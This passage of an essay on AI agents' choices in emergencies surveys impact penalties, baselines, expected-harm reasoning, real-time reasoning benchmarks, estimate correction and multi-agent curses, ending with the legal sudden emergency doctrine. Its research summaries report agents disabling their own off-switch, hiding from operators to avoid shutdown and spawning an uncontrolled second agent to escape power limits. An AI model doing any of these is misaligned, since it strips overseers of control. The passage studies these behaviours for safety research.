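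A simple measure of impact is whether the agent could still get back to the baseline state. However, this gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred, since both are irreversible. Krakovna and colleagues replaced it with relative reachability, which counts how many other states the agent has put out of reach:

*d*(*s*, *s*′) = (1/*n*) Σ max(reach(*s*′, *x*) − reach(*s*, *x*), 0)

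Here *s* is the current state, *s*′ is the baseline state, and the sum runs over all *n* possible states *x*. The term reach(*s*, *x*) measures how easily the agent could get from *s* to *x*. It equals the expected value of *γ* to the power *N*, where *N* is the number of steps the agent needs on the best route and *γ* is a discount factor between 0 and 1. It is 1 if the agent is already at *x* and 0 if the agent can never get there. If *γ* is 1, the number of steps doesn't matter and reach(*s*, *x*) is the probability of ever arriving. Because of the maximum with 0, the sum counts only losses of reachability relative to the baseline.

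Suppose *γ* is 1 and the database agent deletes files that have no backup. If this makes a quarter of all states unreachable, the penalty is 0.25. The penalty is 0 if the agent instead moves the files to another disk and can move them back. Relative reachability therefore favours reversible interventions without anyone having to list which files matter.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, look at goals where relative reachability looks at states. Their method, attainable utility preservation, asks how much an action changes what the agent could achieve if it had some other goal. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, each standing for one such goal, and these can be random. The penalty is

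Penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

where *a* is the action, ∅ is the no-op, and the sum runs over the auxiliary goals *i*. *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the total reward, discounted for delay, that the agent could collect for goal *i* if it took action *a* in state *s* and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The agent then maximises an adjusted reward:

*r*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* × Penalty(*s*, *a*) / Scale(*s*)

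Here *r* is the task reward and *λ* is the penalty weight, which has the same role as Armstrong and Levinstein's *μ*. Scale(*s*) is usually the sum of the values *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅), and it keeps the result from depending on the size of the auxiliary rewards.

Random goals can be useful because many goals depend on the same things. Breaking an expensive machine in a factory makes it harder to make almost any product, including the one the owners really wanted. An agent that stays able to pursue many goals will therefore probably stay able to pursue the right one, even if its designers specified a different one.

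Turner and colleagues penalise gains as well as losses in an agent's ability to pursue goals. If an agent will be shut down unless it acts, hiding from its operators would increase its ability to pursue nearly every goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not deter it from hiding. Penalising gains is not a complete safeguard, because Naiff and Goel report that an agent can get around limits on its own power by creating a second agent that it does not control. The penalty covers only what the first agent could attain.

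### What the experiments found

Krakovna and colleagues tested combinations of baselines and measures in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. They scored results from 0 for the unwanted behaviour to 1 for the best behaviour. Relative reachability scored 0 in the sushi world with the starting-state baseline, and 0 in the vase world with the inaction baseline and a discount factor below 1. Relative reachability and attainable utility both did well in every world with the stepwise baseline.

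These results may overstate how well the method works in practice. For each penalty and world, the researchers tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that scored best on a measure of what the designers really wanted. People who use a penalty because they cannot write down that measure could not choose the weight this way.

Turner and colleagues ran five tests, and the full version of attainable utility preservation, with the stepwise baseline and rollouts, passed them all. When they switched to the inaction baseline, the agent put the vase back on the belt. With the starting-state baseline, it stopped a pallet on its way to a worker and disabled its own off-switch. A version whose penalty counted only losses also disabled the switch. Five random auxiliary goals were enough to produce cautious behaviour.

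Stopping the pallet counted as a failure because workers should be free to do their work. If the pallet had been about to crush the worker, stopping it would have been right. Passing this test shows that an agent leaves ordinary processes alone, which is valuable, but is not evidence that it would behave well in an emergency.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, moved to SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which patterns of living cells grow and die by simple rules. The agent had to create or remove certain cells, and the side effect was damage to green cells, which its reward ignored. The researchers used a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network derived from random exploration.

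In the hardest task, where new cells kept appearing at random, the penalised agent earned 111% as much reward and caused 39% as many side effects as a similar agent with no penalty. Other tasks gave weaker results. In one, the penalty removed only about a quarter of the side effects, and in another it removed over a third but also lowered the reward. A cruder penalty on any difference from the starting state worked well in tasks where little changed by itself. In the task with new cells, an agent with this cruder penalty wandered erratically and usually earned nothing.

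Turner and colleagues also varied the penalty weight in one of the SafeLife tasks. The agent became more cautious at 0.5, five times the usual value, and stopped moving entirely at higher values.

### An emergency in numbers

It is easy to see why an agent would stop moving. Suppose the database agent uses attainable utility preservation with the stepwise baseline and without the scale term. If it does nothing, the crash costs it 10 units of task reward. If it deletes files, it avoids that cost but shifts two auxiliary values, one by 3 and the other by 4. The two options score as follows:

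- Doing nothing scores −10 − (*λ* × 0) = −10.
- Deleting the files scores 0 − *λ* × (3 + 4) = −7*λ*.

The agent does nothing once *λ* exceeds 10/7, or about 1.43. With a weight of 1, deleting scores −7, so the agent chooses it. With a weight of 2, deleting scores −14, so the agent lets the server crash. The no-op never incurs a penalty, however much the crash damages the auxiliary goals, because the stepwise baseline compares the no-op with itself.

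This resembles the moderate deontologist's rule, *A* > *kS*, with *λ* in place of *k* and the penalty of 7 in place of the expected spillover *S*. As with that rule, a bad enough emergency can still justify acting. If the harm from the crash were 100, the agent would delete the files for any *λ* below about 14.

But *S* measures harm, and the penalty measures change of any kind. Perhaps the value that shifts by 3 is the agent's ability to answer customers' queries, which the crash would reduce and the deletion would preserve. The agent then pays a penalty partly for the good that its intervention does. How much this matters depends on how the designer counts the shifts:

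| How the penalty counts the shifts | Penalty before weighting | The agent stays still once *λ* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of both shifts | 7 | 1.43 |
| Average of the shifts, as in SafeLife | 3.5 | 2.86 |
| Losses only, if the shift of 3 is a gain | 4 | 2.5 |

If the scale term is restored and the two auxiliary values add up to 14 when the agent does nothing, the scaled penalty is 0.5 and the cut-off rises to 20. But a crash that would also ruin the auxiliary goals reduces that total, and the penalty grows because it is divided by the total. For a given loss of task reward, the agent can therefore be less likely to act in an emergency that also threatens its auxiliary goals.

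The penalty is more helpful when the agent has several ways to intervene. Suppose it could also prevent the crash by moving files to another disk, which shifts each auxiliary value by only 0.5. With a weight of 2, moving the files scores −2, doing nothing scores −10 and deleting them scores −14, so the agent moves the files, the intervention with the least spillover. If deletion were the only remedy, the same weight would make the agent too passive, and it would let the crash happen.

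All of this assumes that the task reward includes the cost of the crash. If the designers forgot about crashes and rewarded the agent only for finishing its nightly reports, doing nothing would score 0 and the agent would stay still at any positive penalty weight. An impact penalty can discourage side effects that the designers forgot to include in the reward, but it gives the agent no reason to prevent a harm that they forgot to include.

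*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested this in gridworlds based on a Chinese story in which a boy, Sima Guang, smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent earned reward only for reaching a goal quickly. In four of the worlds, it could smash a vat to free a person trapped inside. With a penalty on losses relative to the stepwise baseline, the agent rescued the person in at most 0.3% of runs in each of them.

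The penalty was the main cause of the failure to rescue people in only one of the four worlds. In the other three, the agent rarely or never rescued anyone even without the penalty. In the fourth, the vat stood on the shortest path to the goal, so the unpenalised agent smashed it and freed the person by accident 98.7% of the time.

Tong and colleagues then added a reward for improving the other person's position, which the agent estimated by applying its own auxiliary values to that person's location. The rescue rate rose above 99% in all four worlds, and the agent still avoided breaking vats unnecessarily in worlds with nobody trapped. But the agent had to be told, in effect, that other people's positions matter, and low-impact methods were supposed to make that kind of instruction unnecessary.

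### When doing nothing is dangerous

Preferring the no-op is safe only if doing nothing is safe. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that inaction is usually safe for a cleaning robot but disastrous for an agent driving on a highway. The problem is worst for the stepwise baseline, which at every step compares the agent's action with letting go of the controls. The inaction baseline can also fail, for instance when the agent takes over from a human driver while the car is moving.

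For the automated vehicle, the no-op is to send no new command, so the car continues at its current speed. This differs from the default course, which is to brake in its lane. Measured from the no-op, braking and swerving both count as impact, and the only option without a penalty is to hit the pedestrian without slowing down.

A stepwise baseline also draws the line between doing and allowing in an odd place. It would penalise Foot's tram driver for steering but not for running over the five, because in running them over the driver did nothing new. The penalty therefore applies to the driver as it would to a bystander.

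A dangerous no-op can also hide side effects. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car that would crash at the next bend if the agent did nothing. The agent is not penalised for spilling coffee on the seats, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

Rollouts create another problem for interventions that take several steps. Lindner and colleagues note that if the simulation assumes the agent will do nothing after its first action, a robot can consider jumping but cannot plan its landing. A car that could swerve briefly into an empty lane and return would evaluate the first turn of the wheel as if the wheel would stay turned. A database agent that has to pause a service before moving its files would count the pause as permanent. In both cases, an intervention that would have ended well is penalised too heavily.

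Lindner and colleagues also argue that these baselines can reward inaction in general. In some environments, ordinary actions like moving around have large and unpredictable consequences, so every action looks like a large departure from doing nothing. If the penalty's weight is high, the agent does nothing, and if it is low enough for the agent to act, the penalty may no longer prevent real damage. Better prediction makes this worse, because an agent that foresees more consequences is penalised for more of them. Ordinary actions often have large consequences in emergencies too. For example, braking half a second earlier can decide whether there is a collision.

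Offsetting is less clearly bad than the example of the vase on the belt suggests. An agent that goes shopping has to open the front door, and if it leaves the door open, the wind may knock over a vase inside. Closing the door undoes an effect of the agent's own action and is obviously right. The stepwise baseline gives the agent no reason to close it, because the agent already incurred the penalty for the broken vase when it opened the door. Lindner and colleagues distinguish undoing a step taken towards the task, such as opening the door, from undoing the task's result, such as the rescue of the vase on the belt.

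The distinction is useful in emergencies, where an agent may have to switch off the billing system for a minute and should then switch it back on. Naiff and Goel suggest a compromise in which the agent plans over a limited period and compares the whole plan with doing nothing for that period. This encourages the agent to clean up after itself within the period. They think reversing older changes is more dangerous, since people may have made decisions that depend on those changes.

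### Replacing the no-op

Lindner and colleagues themselves suggest the most direct reply to their objection, which is to use a policy that experts know to be safe as the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of following the road. For the vehicle facing a pedestrian, the baseline could be braking in the lane, so that braking would not be penalised but swerving still would. Engineers already build policies of this kind as fallbacks. But Lindner and colleagues warn that designing one takes a lot of time and is not always possible. Following a generally safe policy can also still injure someone, as happened when the Cruise vehicle pulled over.

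Another reply is to penalise only harmful change. Lindner and colleagues show why some such distinction is necessary. In their example, an AI runs a chemical plant and is penalised for each kilogram of waste, so it has a reason to choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. Similarly, a database agent penalised for each gigabyte it deleted would delete 1 gigabyte of customer orders rather than 5 gigabytes of temporary files.

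Someone still has to specify which changes are harmful. Counting only losses in reachability or attainable utility is a rough attempt. It would avoid penalising the database agent for helping customers, but it would also bring back the off-switch problem. A more accurate version would have to assign values to different kinds of loss, and the designers could get those values wrong just as they could get the original reward wrong. For a narrow job, though, they may not need a complete theory of value. Telling a database agent that temporary files matter less than orders is much easier than telling it everything people care about.

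A third possible baseline is the expected performance of an agent that always delegates to a human. According to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), Vanessa Kosoy proposed this in a 2021 blog post, for a setting where the agent can delegate at every step.

The delegation baseline sets a minimum for expected performance and does not penalise each change the agent makes, so it can allow a large intervention that turns out well. The minimum is demanding when a competent engineer is available, because the agent must expect to do at least as well as the engineer would. When nobody can answer within 90 seconds, always delegating means letting the disk fill, so the agent only has to expect a result at least as good as a crashed server. The agent then has more freedom to act when nobody can check its judgement. That may be right if its estimates are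 good, but the baseline does not improve them.

Marklund and colleagues use a different standard, the baseline value, which is the value people would get if nobody deployed the agent. An agent that does worse than this is detrimental. To distinguish a broken vase from a catastrophe, they add a second reference point, the orthogonal value, which is the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with what people want. In their example from the building game Minecraft, this might be the value of a world of randomly chosen blocks in place of a city that a player spent years building.

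Performance *V* is catastrophic to degree *η*, a number from 0 to 1, if

*V* ≤ *ηV*⊥ + (1 − *η*)*V*₀

where *V*⊥ is the orthogonal value and *V*₀ is the baseline value. In one of their gridworlds, *V*₀ is about 7.8 and *V*⊥ is 0, so an agent is catastrophic to degree 0.5 if its expected performance is 3.9 or less. Most mistakes in a database emergency would fall well short of this. Deleting one team's files is detrimental, but it leaves most of what people have built intact.

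"No agent deployed" is also a better comparison for the vehicle than "the agent does nothing". If nobody had deployed the car, it would not be heading for the pedestrian, though a human driver might have been. Passivity therefore doesn't excuse a car that hits someone because it sent no command. However, Marklund and colleagues' definition averages over everything the designer is uncertain about, so it applies to a whole design. A designer can use it to show that a fleet of cars does more harm than good, but not to decide whether one of those cars should swerve.

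### Penalties for language-model agents

Relative reachability requires comparing all pairs of states, which is impossible for an agent that works on a real server. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts attainable utility preservation to language-model agents by replacing the auxiliary values with scores from overseers, which can be smaller language models. The main agent scores each possible action for usefulness, and each overseer scores the same actions by its own criteria. The penalty for an action is the difference between an overseer's score for that action and its score for a baseline action, summed over all overseers.

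They also prove a general version of the 10/7 calculation. Each alternative to the baseline action has a ratio, which is its advantage in usefulness divided by its penalty. Once the weight reaches the largest of these ratios, the agent always takes the baseline action. In the database example, deleting the files has an advantage of 10 and a penalty of 7, which gives the earlier cut-off of 10/7. Moving them has the same advantage but a penalty of only 1, so with that option available the agent always takes the baseline action only if the weight is at least 10.

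Overman and Bayati adjust the weight as the agent acts. The designer chooses an acceptable long-run rate of violations, and the method raises the weight after a violation and lowers it after a safe action. They tested this on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games in which people have labelled the unethical choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the game, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers, each with a different concern, such as honesty or preventing harm.

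In one game, the agent without a penalty had a violation rate of 21.5% and an average reward of 54.0. With a target rate of 15%, violations fell to 12.7% and the reward was about the same. With a target of 5%, violations fell to 6.2% and the reward dropped to 39.5. An agent that always took the baseline action had no violations and an average reward of 35.0. Moderate caution therefore had little effect on reward in this game, but strict caution reduced it substantially.

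The guarantee behind these numbers assumes that the baseline action never causes a violation or other loss. That assumption fails in an emergency if the baseline is to wait. Suppose the database agent waits, the server crashes, and the method records a loss. The method treats every loss as a sign of too little caution, so it raises the weight and makes the agent more likely to wait next time, even though waiting led to the loss. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that finding a suitable baseline can be hard, and that their method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes because it controls an average rate over many decisions.

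The games in their experiment had no explicit no-op, so they defined the baseline at each step as the available action with the fewest violations. They counted only violations beyond that minimum, so the agent was not held responsible when every choice was bad. This answers the objection that doing nothing may be unsafe. In the vehicle case, the baseline would be whichever of braking and swerving did less harm. But to find that action, the agent has to estimate the harm from every option before the disk fills or the car reaches the pedestrian.

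## Acting on the best estimate, corrected for haste

An agent that can estimate the harm from every option can use a simpler rule than an impact penalty and choose the option with the lowest expected harm, whether or not it is the default. On this view, a death from braking is as bad as a death from swerving, so the weight *k* in the moderate deontologist's rule is 1. But an agent in an emergency has to estimate harm quickly, so supporters of this approach must also explain how far to trust the estimates and how long to spend on them.

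### Risk management on the road

In *Can You Program Ethics Into a Self-Driving Car?*, Goodall (2016) imagines a lawsuit in 2034 over a driverless car that killed a drunken man who tripped off the pavement in front of it. The car had no time to brake, but it could have crossed the double yellow line and hit an empty driverless vehicle in the next lane. The family's lawyer asks the lead software designer why the car didn't swerve. Someone who wants the car to minimise harm would say it should have swerved, since a damaged vehicle is much less bad than a death. D'Amato and colleagues' principles seem to forbid the swerve.

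Goodall, a transportation researcher in Virginia, recommends an approach from risk management, which defines a risk as the size of a misfortune multiplied by its likelihood. For each option *a*, the software adds up these products:

expected harm of *a* = Σ *p*(*o* | *a*) × *m*(*o*)

Here the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, *p*(*o* | *a*) is the probability of an outcome if the car chooses *a*, and *m*(*o*) is how bad the outcome would be. Goodall takes an example from a Google patent, in which a car can change lanes to get a better view of a traffic light. Changing lanes carries a small risk of a crash, for example if a sensor is faulty. The car changes lanes if the benefits outweigh the risks by a reasonable margin.

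The same arithmetic shows how likely it must be that the next lane is clear before the car should swerve. Goodall notes that a car will rarely be certain of this. Its confidence might be 98% or 99.99%, and engineers must decide beforehand how much is enough, and whether the answer differs for a plastic bag and a fallen pedestrian. Suppose that hitting the pedestrian does 100 units of harm, hitting the bag does 0.01, and a collision in the next lane does 200. The car should then swerve to avoid the pedestrian if the probability that the lane is clear is above 50%, but to avoid the bag only if it is above 99.995%. A single threshold of 98% would be too low for the bag and too high for the pedestrian.

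Adding up harm can obscure who bears it. In another Google patent, a car driving between a large truck and a small car moves slightly towards the small car, which reduces the total risk but puts more of it on the small car's occupants. Goodall also points out that a car programmed to value all lives equally would give more room to a motorcyclist without a helmet than to one with full protective gear, which seems to punish the careful rider. Designers could count unfairness as a further harm, though they would have to decide how much weight to give it. This approach would not satisfy people who think the person on the pavement has a right not to be hit.

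### Whether the estimates are good enough

Critics, including Gerdes, object that nobody can predict crashes precisely enough for this to work, and Goodall partly agrees. A typical American driver crashes about once every 12 years, so it will take a long time to get plausible probabilities for every kind of crash, even with data from many automated cars. Severity is even harder to estimate. Insurers can price a damaged bumper, but the $9.1 million that the US Department of Transportation recommended spending to prevent one death leaves out much of what matters morally.

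One reply is that every rule depends on some estimate. A rule against swerving towards anyone forbids the swerve whether the chance of hitting a cyclist is 2% or 90%. If the aim is to reduce harm, such a rule makes sense only if someone has judged that these swerves usually do more harm than good, or that cars cannot tell the two cases apart. Obeying the law doesn't remove the need for estimates either. Virginia allows a driver to cross the line in some emergencies if the movement "can be made safely", so, as Goodall observes, the car's developer has to decide what is safe.

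This reply is correct, but it does not show that the car should make the estimate itself. The designers of a rule can study many crashes, while the car has one hurried and imperfect view of the road, so a rule based on averages can do better than a detailed estimate that is mostly error.

However, the car only needs to predict outcomes well enough to rank its options. If one option is ten times as harmful as the other, the car will still choose correctly when each estimate is wrong by a factor of three. Finer predictions matter most when the options are about equally harmful, but then choosing the wrong one adds little harm.

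### When to stop thinking

Better estimates usually take longer. Russell and Subramanian point out in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that a perfectly rational agent would act at every instant to maximise its expected utility, which is impossible in any non-trivial environment because choosing an action takes time. Some programs eventually find the action that would have been best when they started, but a chess program of this kind may take 10⁵⁰ times too long to find the right move.

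Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald therefore treated each step of thinking as something an agent can choose to do or not, with its own costs and benefits. Reasoning about which steps to take is called metareasoning. According to a summary of their work by Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, the agent always has a current best action *α*, and the value of a further computation *S* is

*V*(*S*) = *U*(*α*ₛ) − *U*(*α*) − *TC*(|*S*|)

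where *α*ₛ is the action the agent would prefer after the computation, *U* is how good an action is apart from any delay, and *TC*(|*S*|) is the cost of the time that the computation takes. The agent can't know these values in advance, so it has to estimate them. It keeps doing the computation with the highest value until every remaining one has a negative value, and then does *α*.

In the earlier example of the failing database, a crash loses 100 hours of work, and deleting files that are in use loses 200. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 40% chance that the files are in use. Deleting them has an expected loss of 80 hours, while waiting loses 100, so deletion is currently the better choice. Suppose also that a 20-second check would settle the question. The agent would then delete the files if they were unused and wait if they were not, for an expected loss of 40 hours. If 60 seconds remain,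 the agent should run the check. If only 15 seconds remain, the disk will fill before the check finishes, so an agent that minimises expected harm should delete the files immediately. If the agent already knows that the files are unused, another check would waste time because it could not change the agent's choice.

What Liu calls the "current default action", *α*, differs from the agent's default course. While the agent runs its check, *α* is to delete the files, but the default course is still to wait. If time runs out, the agent will wait unless its designers have arranged for it to carry out *α* at the deadline.

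Delay can also change what the agent should do. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) describes a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. If she is in respiratory failure and nobody treats her at once, she may have a cardiac arrest. If she is not in respiratory failure, putting her on a ventilator may lead to a long hospital stay and a high risk of dying from a disease such as pneumonia. A computer can refine its estimate of the probability of respiratory failure, but the benefit of the ventilator shrinks as it computes.

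Let *B* be the benefit of treating her if she is in failure, and *C* the harm of treating her if she is not. In their model, the computer should recommend the ventilator only if the probability of failure exceeds *C*/(*B* + *C*). If *C* is 1, this threshold rises from 20% to 50% as delay reduces *B* from 4 to 1. So the longer the computer takes, the more probable failure must be before it should recommend treatment. Delay can therefore make the default the better choice, even for someone with no moral preference for it.

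Working out the exact value of a computation can take longer than the computation itself. A common shortcut is to assume that each computation will be the last. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, show how this can make an agent stop too early. In their example, an emergency manager runs simulations to decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado. One simulation may not be enough to show that a city is safe, so it seems worthless, even though two or more could show it. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, had already concluded that the assumption does not hold in general. Even so, their Othello program soundly beat a standard search method while examining far fewer positions.

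Callaway and colleagues' alternative starts from two quantities that are easier to calculate. Ignoring the penalty for taking time, thinking is worth at least as much as one more step and at most as much as perfect information, and their method learns how to combine these two limits. In a simple prediction task, it did between 7% and 36% better than the shortcut whenever the best policy was to make more than one observation. But when the penalty for thinking was high, only the value of a single step mattered. This is somewhat reassuring for agents in emergencies, where that penalty is nearly always high, although the result comes from a toy problem.

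An agent may not know when its time will run out. Anytime algorithms help because they produce a usable answer early and improve it for as long as they run. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys ways to control systems that combine several of these algorithms, for problems where finding the best answer would take too long or cost too much. The automated vehicle could start braking immediately and use the remaining time to decide whether to steer as well. The database agent could send its alert and then look for files it can safely move.

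### Tests in which the world does not wait

Language models usually reason while their environment stands still. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested them in three games that continued while they reasoned, including one in which a player crosses a busy road. The game advanced each time the model had generated a fixed number of tokens, or fragments of text. If the model had not chosen an action by then, the game applied a default, which was to keep moving in the same direction or, in a cooking game, to stand idle.

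An agent that planned at length scored 0.92 out of 1 when it had 32,000 tokens per step, and 0.05 when it had 4,000. Sometimes it followed an outdated plan. For example, it steered a snake into a wall because the snake had moved during the planning. Time pressure did not affect an agent that answered quickly, but that agent's score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder.

Cutting the slow model off at the deadline did not help, because its unfinished reasoning usually contained no action. Wen and colleagues got closer to an anytime algorithm, which can give a usable answer whenever it is stopped, by running two models at once. One planned continuously, while the other read the unfinished plan and chose an action before each deadline. With both models running, the score fell only from 0.90 to 0.58 as the time per step shrank. At the speed they measured, about 0.047 seconds per token,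 a database agent could generate about 1,900 tokens in 90 seconds, less than half the tightest limit they tested, though a faster model could generate more.

Newer models also do much worse when the clock is running. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 frontier models on 50 tasks, such as bidding in a live auction and steering around obstacles. The best success rate in real time was 44%. Claude Opus 5, set to reason at length, completed 70% of the tasks when the clock stopped while it was thinking, but only 14% when the clock kept running.

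Tang and colleagues compared six models with less and more reasoning. With the clock stopped, more reasoning improved every model's success rate. In real time, the results were mixed, and GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate fell from 16% to 8%. In a board game, Gemini 3.8 Flash spent 12.5 seconds rechecking coordinates after noting that it had ten seconds to move. But thinking less is not enough. Three models with no adjustable reasoning almost never failed by thinking too long, yet about a quarter of their failures came from acting when they should have waited, or vice versa.

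Models can learn when to stop. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, trained copies of a small language model on a game in which a frog crosses a road, and tested them on a version that they had not seen in training. They distinguished failure by action, where the frog made a bad move, from failure by inaction, where a car hit the frog while the model was still thinking. With the least time to think, the results were as follows:

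| How the model learned to play | Failed by inaction | Failed by action | Won |
|---|---|---|---|
| The game waited for each move | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| A fixed cap on reasoning before each move | 0% | 75.8% | 24.2% |
| The game kept moving, at first slowly | 19.0% | 11.7% | 69.3% |

In the most successful method, the model also received new observations while it was reasoning, so it could revise its decision before acting. Schneider and colleagues caution that they tested only one small model, in simple two-dimensional games. A bad move in these games harms only the player, so the results show whether an agent can act in time, but not whether it would weigh spillover properly.

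### Correcting a hasty estimate

When time runs out, the agent has an estimate that is probably less accurate than it would like. It should combine this estimate with what it knew before the emergency. Let *x* be its estimate of the net benefit of intervening, which is the expected harm averted minus the expected spillover (*A* − *S* in the earlier notation). Suppose that the true net benefit in emergencies of this kind has an average of *m* and a standard deviation, or typical spread, of *s*. This is the agent's prior. Suppose also that the errors in its estimates average zero and have a standard deviation of *n*, which is the noise. If both follow a normal distribution, the corrected value is

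*m* + *w*(*x* − *m*), where *w* = *s*² / (*s*² + *n*²)

The weight *w* is close to 1 for an accurate estimate and close to 0 for a very noisy one. The agent should intervene if the corrected value is above zero.

Suppose deleting files in a hurry has usually done more harm than good, with an average net benefit of −2 and a standard deviation of 3. The database agent estimates that this deletion is worth +4. If the noise is 3, *w* is 0.5 and the corrected value is −2 + (0.5 × 6) = +1, so the agent deletes the files. If haste raises the noise to 9, the agent should trust the same estimate less. *w* is then 0.1 and the corrected value is −2 + (0.1 × 6) = −1.4, so the agent leaves the files alone. It would then need an estimate above +18 to justify deletion.

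This looks like an argument for keeping to the default, but it depends on the prior. Suppose the intervention is instead to pause the runaway job, and pausing such jobs has usually helped, with an average net benefit of +2. This time the agent's hasty estimate is −4. Reversing the signs reverses the results:

| Prior average | Agent's estimate | Noise | Corrected value | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
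| −2 | +4 | 3 | +1 | Intervene |
| −2 | +4 | 9 | −1.4 | Keep to the default |
| +2 | −4 | 3 | −1 | Keep to the default |
| +2 | −4 | 9 | +1.4 | Intervene |

Haste is therefore a reason for an agent to do whatever its prior favours, which may not be the default action. It is an epistemic reason to prefer the default only where similar interventions have tended to turn out badly.

The prior also affects how long the agent should think. With a prior of −2 and the same spread of 3, an estimate with noise of 3 improves the expected result by about 0.2 units, because it sometimes reveals a case where intervening is worthwhile. An estimate with noise of 9 improves it by less than 0.01. If that is the best estimate the agent can make in the time it has, and waiting does even slight harm, it should follow the prior straight away.

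The correction works only if the agent knows how noisy its estimates are. An agent that believes its noise is 3 when it is 9 will delete the files. The formula also assumes that the errors average out, but pressure might push them all in one direction. If urgency adds 2 to every estimate, the agent should subtract 2 first, which lowers the corrected value in the table's first row from +1 to 0. Choosing the prior also takes judgement. Deleting old temporary files may have a good record even if deleting files in general has a poor one, and an agent with 90 seconds may not be able to tell whether the files are old temporary ones. Designers can estimate the noise and bias beforehand by running the agent through simulated emergencies and recording its errors.

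### Many options and many agents

Errors in an agent's estimates do more damage when it picks the best-looking of several options. An option can look best because it is good or because the agent has overestimated it, so the chosen option tends to be worse than it looks. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006.

Suppose the database agent considers ten interventions, each worth 1 less than waiting. If its estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking intervention will appear, on average, to be worth about 0.5 more than waiting. If haste raises the standard deviation to 3, that figure rises to about 3.6. Considering more interventions would raise it further, so searching harder can make an agent more confident in a bad choice.

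Smith and Winkler propose correcting each estimate towards a prior before comparing them. This can change which option is best. With the prior of −2 and spread of 3, a familiar fix with an estimate of +2 and noise of 1 has a corrected value of +1.6. An untried fix with an estimate of +4 and noise of 9 has a corrected value of −1.4. The agent should choose the familiar fix, even though its original estimate was half that of the untried one.

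A similar problem arises when several agents consider the same intervention and any of them can carry it out alone. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse in 2016. Even if all the agents mean well, the intervention goes ahead if the most optimistic one favours it, and that agent is the most likely to have overestimated its value.

Suppose deleting the files is truly worth −1, and each agent acts if its estimate is above zero. With noise of 1, a single agent wrongly deletes them 16% of the time. If ten agents have access to the server and their errors are independent, the chance that none deletes the files is 0.84 to the tenth power, or about 18%, so at least one agent deletes them about 82% of the time.

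Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that agents in this position defer to the group, for example by pooling their judgements or voting. If the ten agents delete the files only when at least six are in favour, the chance of a wrong deletion falls to about 0.2%. Software agents on one server might vote within seconds. If the agents cannot communicate, each can require stronger evidence before acting. Raising the threshold for deletion from an estimate above zero to one above about +1.1 brings the chance of a wrong deletion back to 16%.

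The curse is not always a reason to favour the default. That depends on whether a single agent can start the intervention or stop it. If pausing the job is truly worth +1 but any one of the ten agents can cancel the pause, then by the same arithmetic they will wrongly cancel it 82% of the time.

All of these results change if the agents are identical copies. Ten copies of one model that receive the same information and make the same errors will all reach the same estimate, so the chance that at least one wrongly deletes the files is 16%, the same as for a single agent. But a vote no longer helps, because when one copy is wrong, the other nine agree with it. In practice, copies may see different information or reason with some randomness, so their errors may only partly coincide. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the chance that at least one wrongly deletes the files is about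 54%.

A stricter threshold can also backfire. Suppose the true value of deleting the files is +1. Ten independent agents that each require an estimate above +1.1 will still delete them more than 99% of the time, because only one estimate has to be high enough. Ten identical copies will delete them only 45% of the time, compared with 84% with a threshold of zero.

Copies that look after separate systems create a different risk. Suppose ten databases have the same fault, and each agent has a 16% chance of wrongly responding with deletion. Ten independent agents will make 1.6 wrong deletions on average. Identical copies will average the same number, but they will make none 84% of the time and ten the other 16%. Goodall similarly argues that moving away from trucks would matter little as one driver's habit but could have substantial consequences if every driverless car did it. Designers could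 measure how often copies go wrong together by running many of them through the same simulated emergencies.

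## How courts judge conduct in a sudden emergency

An agent that acts on its best estimate will sometimes hurt someone, and the injured person may sue. In the United States the claim would often be for negligence, which means that the defendant owed the injured person reasonable care and caused the harm by failing to take it. Jurors ask what a reasonably careful person would have done in the same circumstances, so a driver whose choice turned out badly may still have been careful.

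The sudden emergency doctrine applies this test to people who had to choose in a hurry. The judge usually presents the doctrine to the jury as an instruction, so most of the leading cases are appeals about whether the judge should have given that instruction.

### The doctrine and its conditions

In *Moran v. Atha Trucking* (1997), the Supreme Court of Appeals of West Virginia traces the sudden emergency doctrine to *Jones v. Boyce*, an English case of 1816 in which a passenger leapt from a badly driven coach. The judge told the jury that the passenger could recover damages if the coach owner's misconduct had forced him to choose between a dangerous leap and certain peril, but not if he had jumped rashly when there was no danger.

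Passengers needed this protection because of contributory negligence, a rule under which plaintiffs got nothing if their own carelessness helped cause the accident. Defendants later used the emergency doctrine to explain their own hurried choices.

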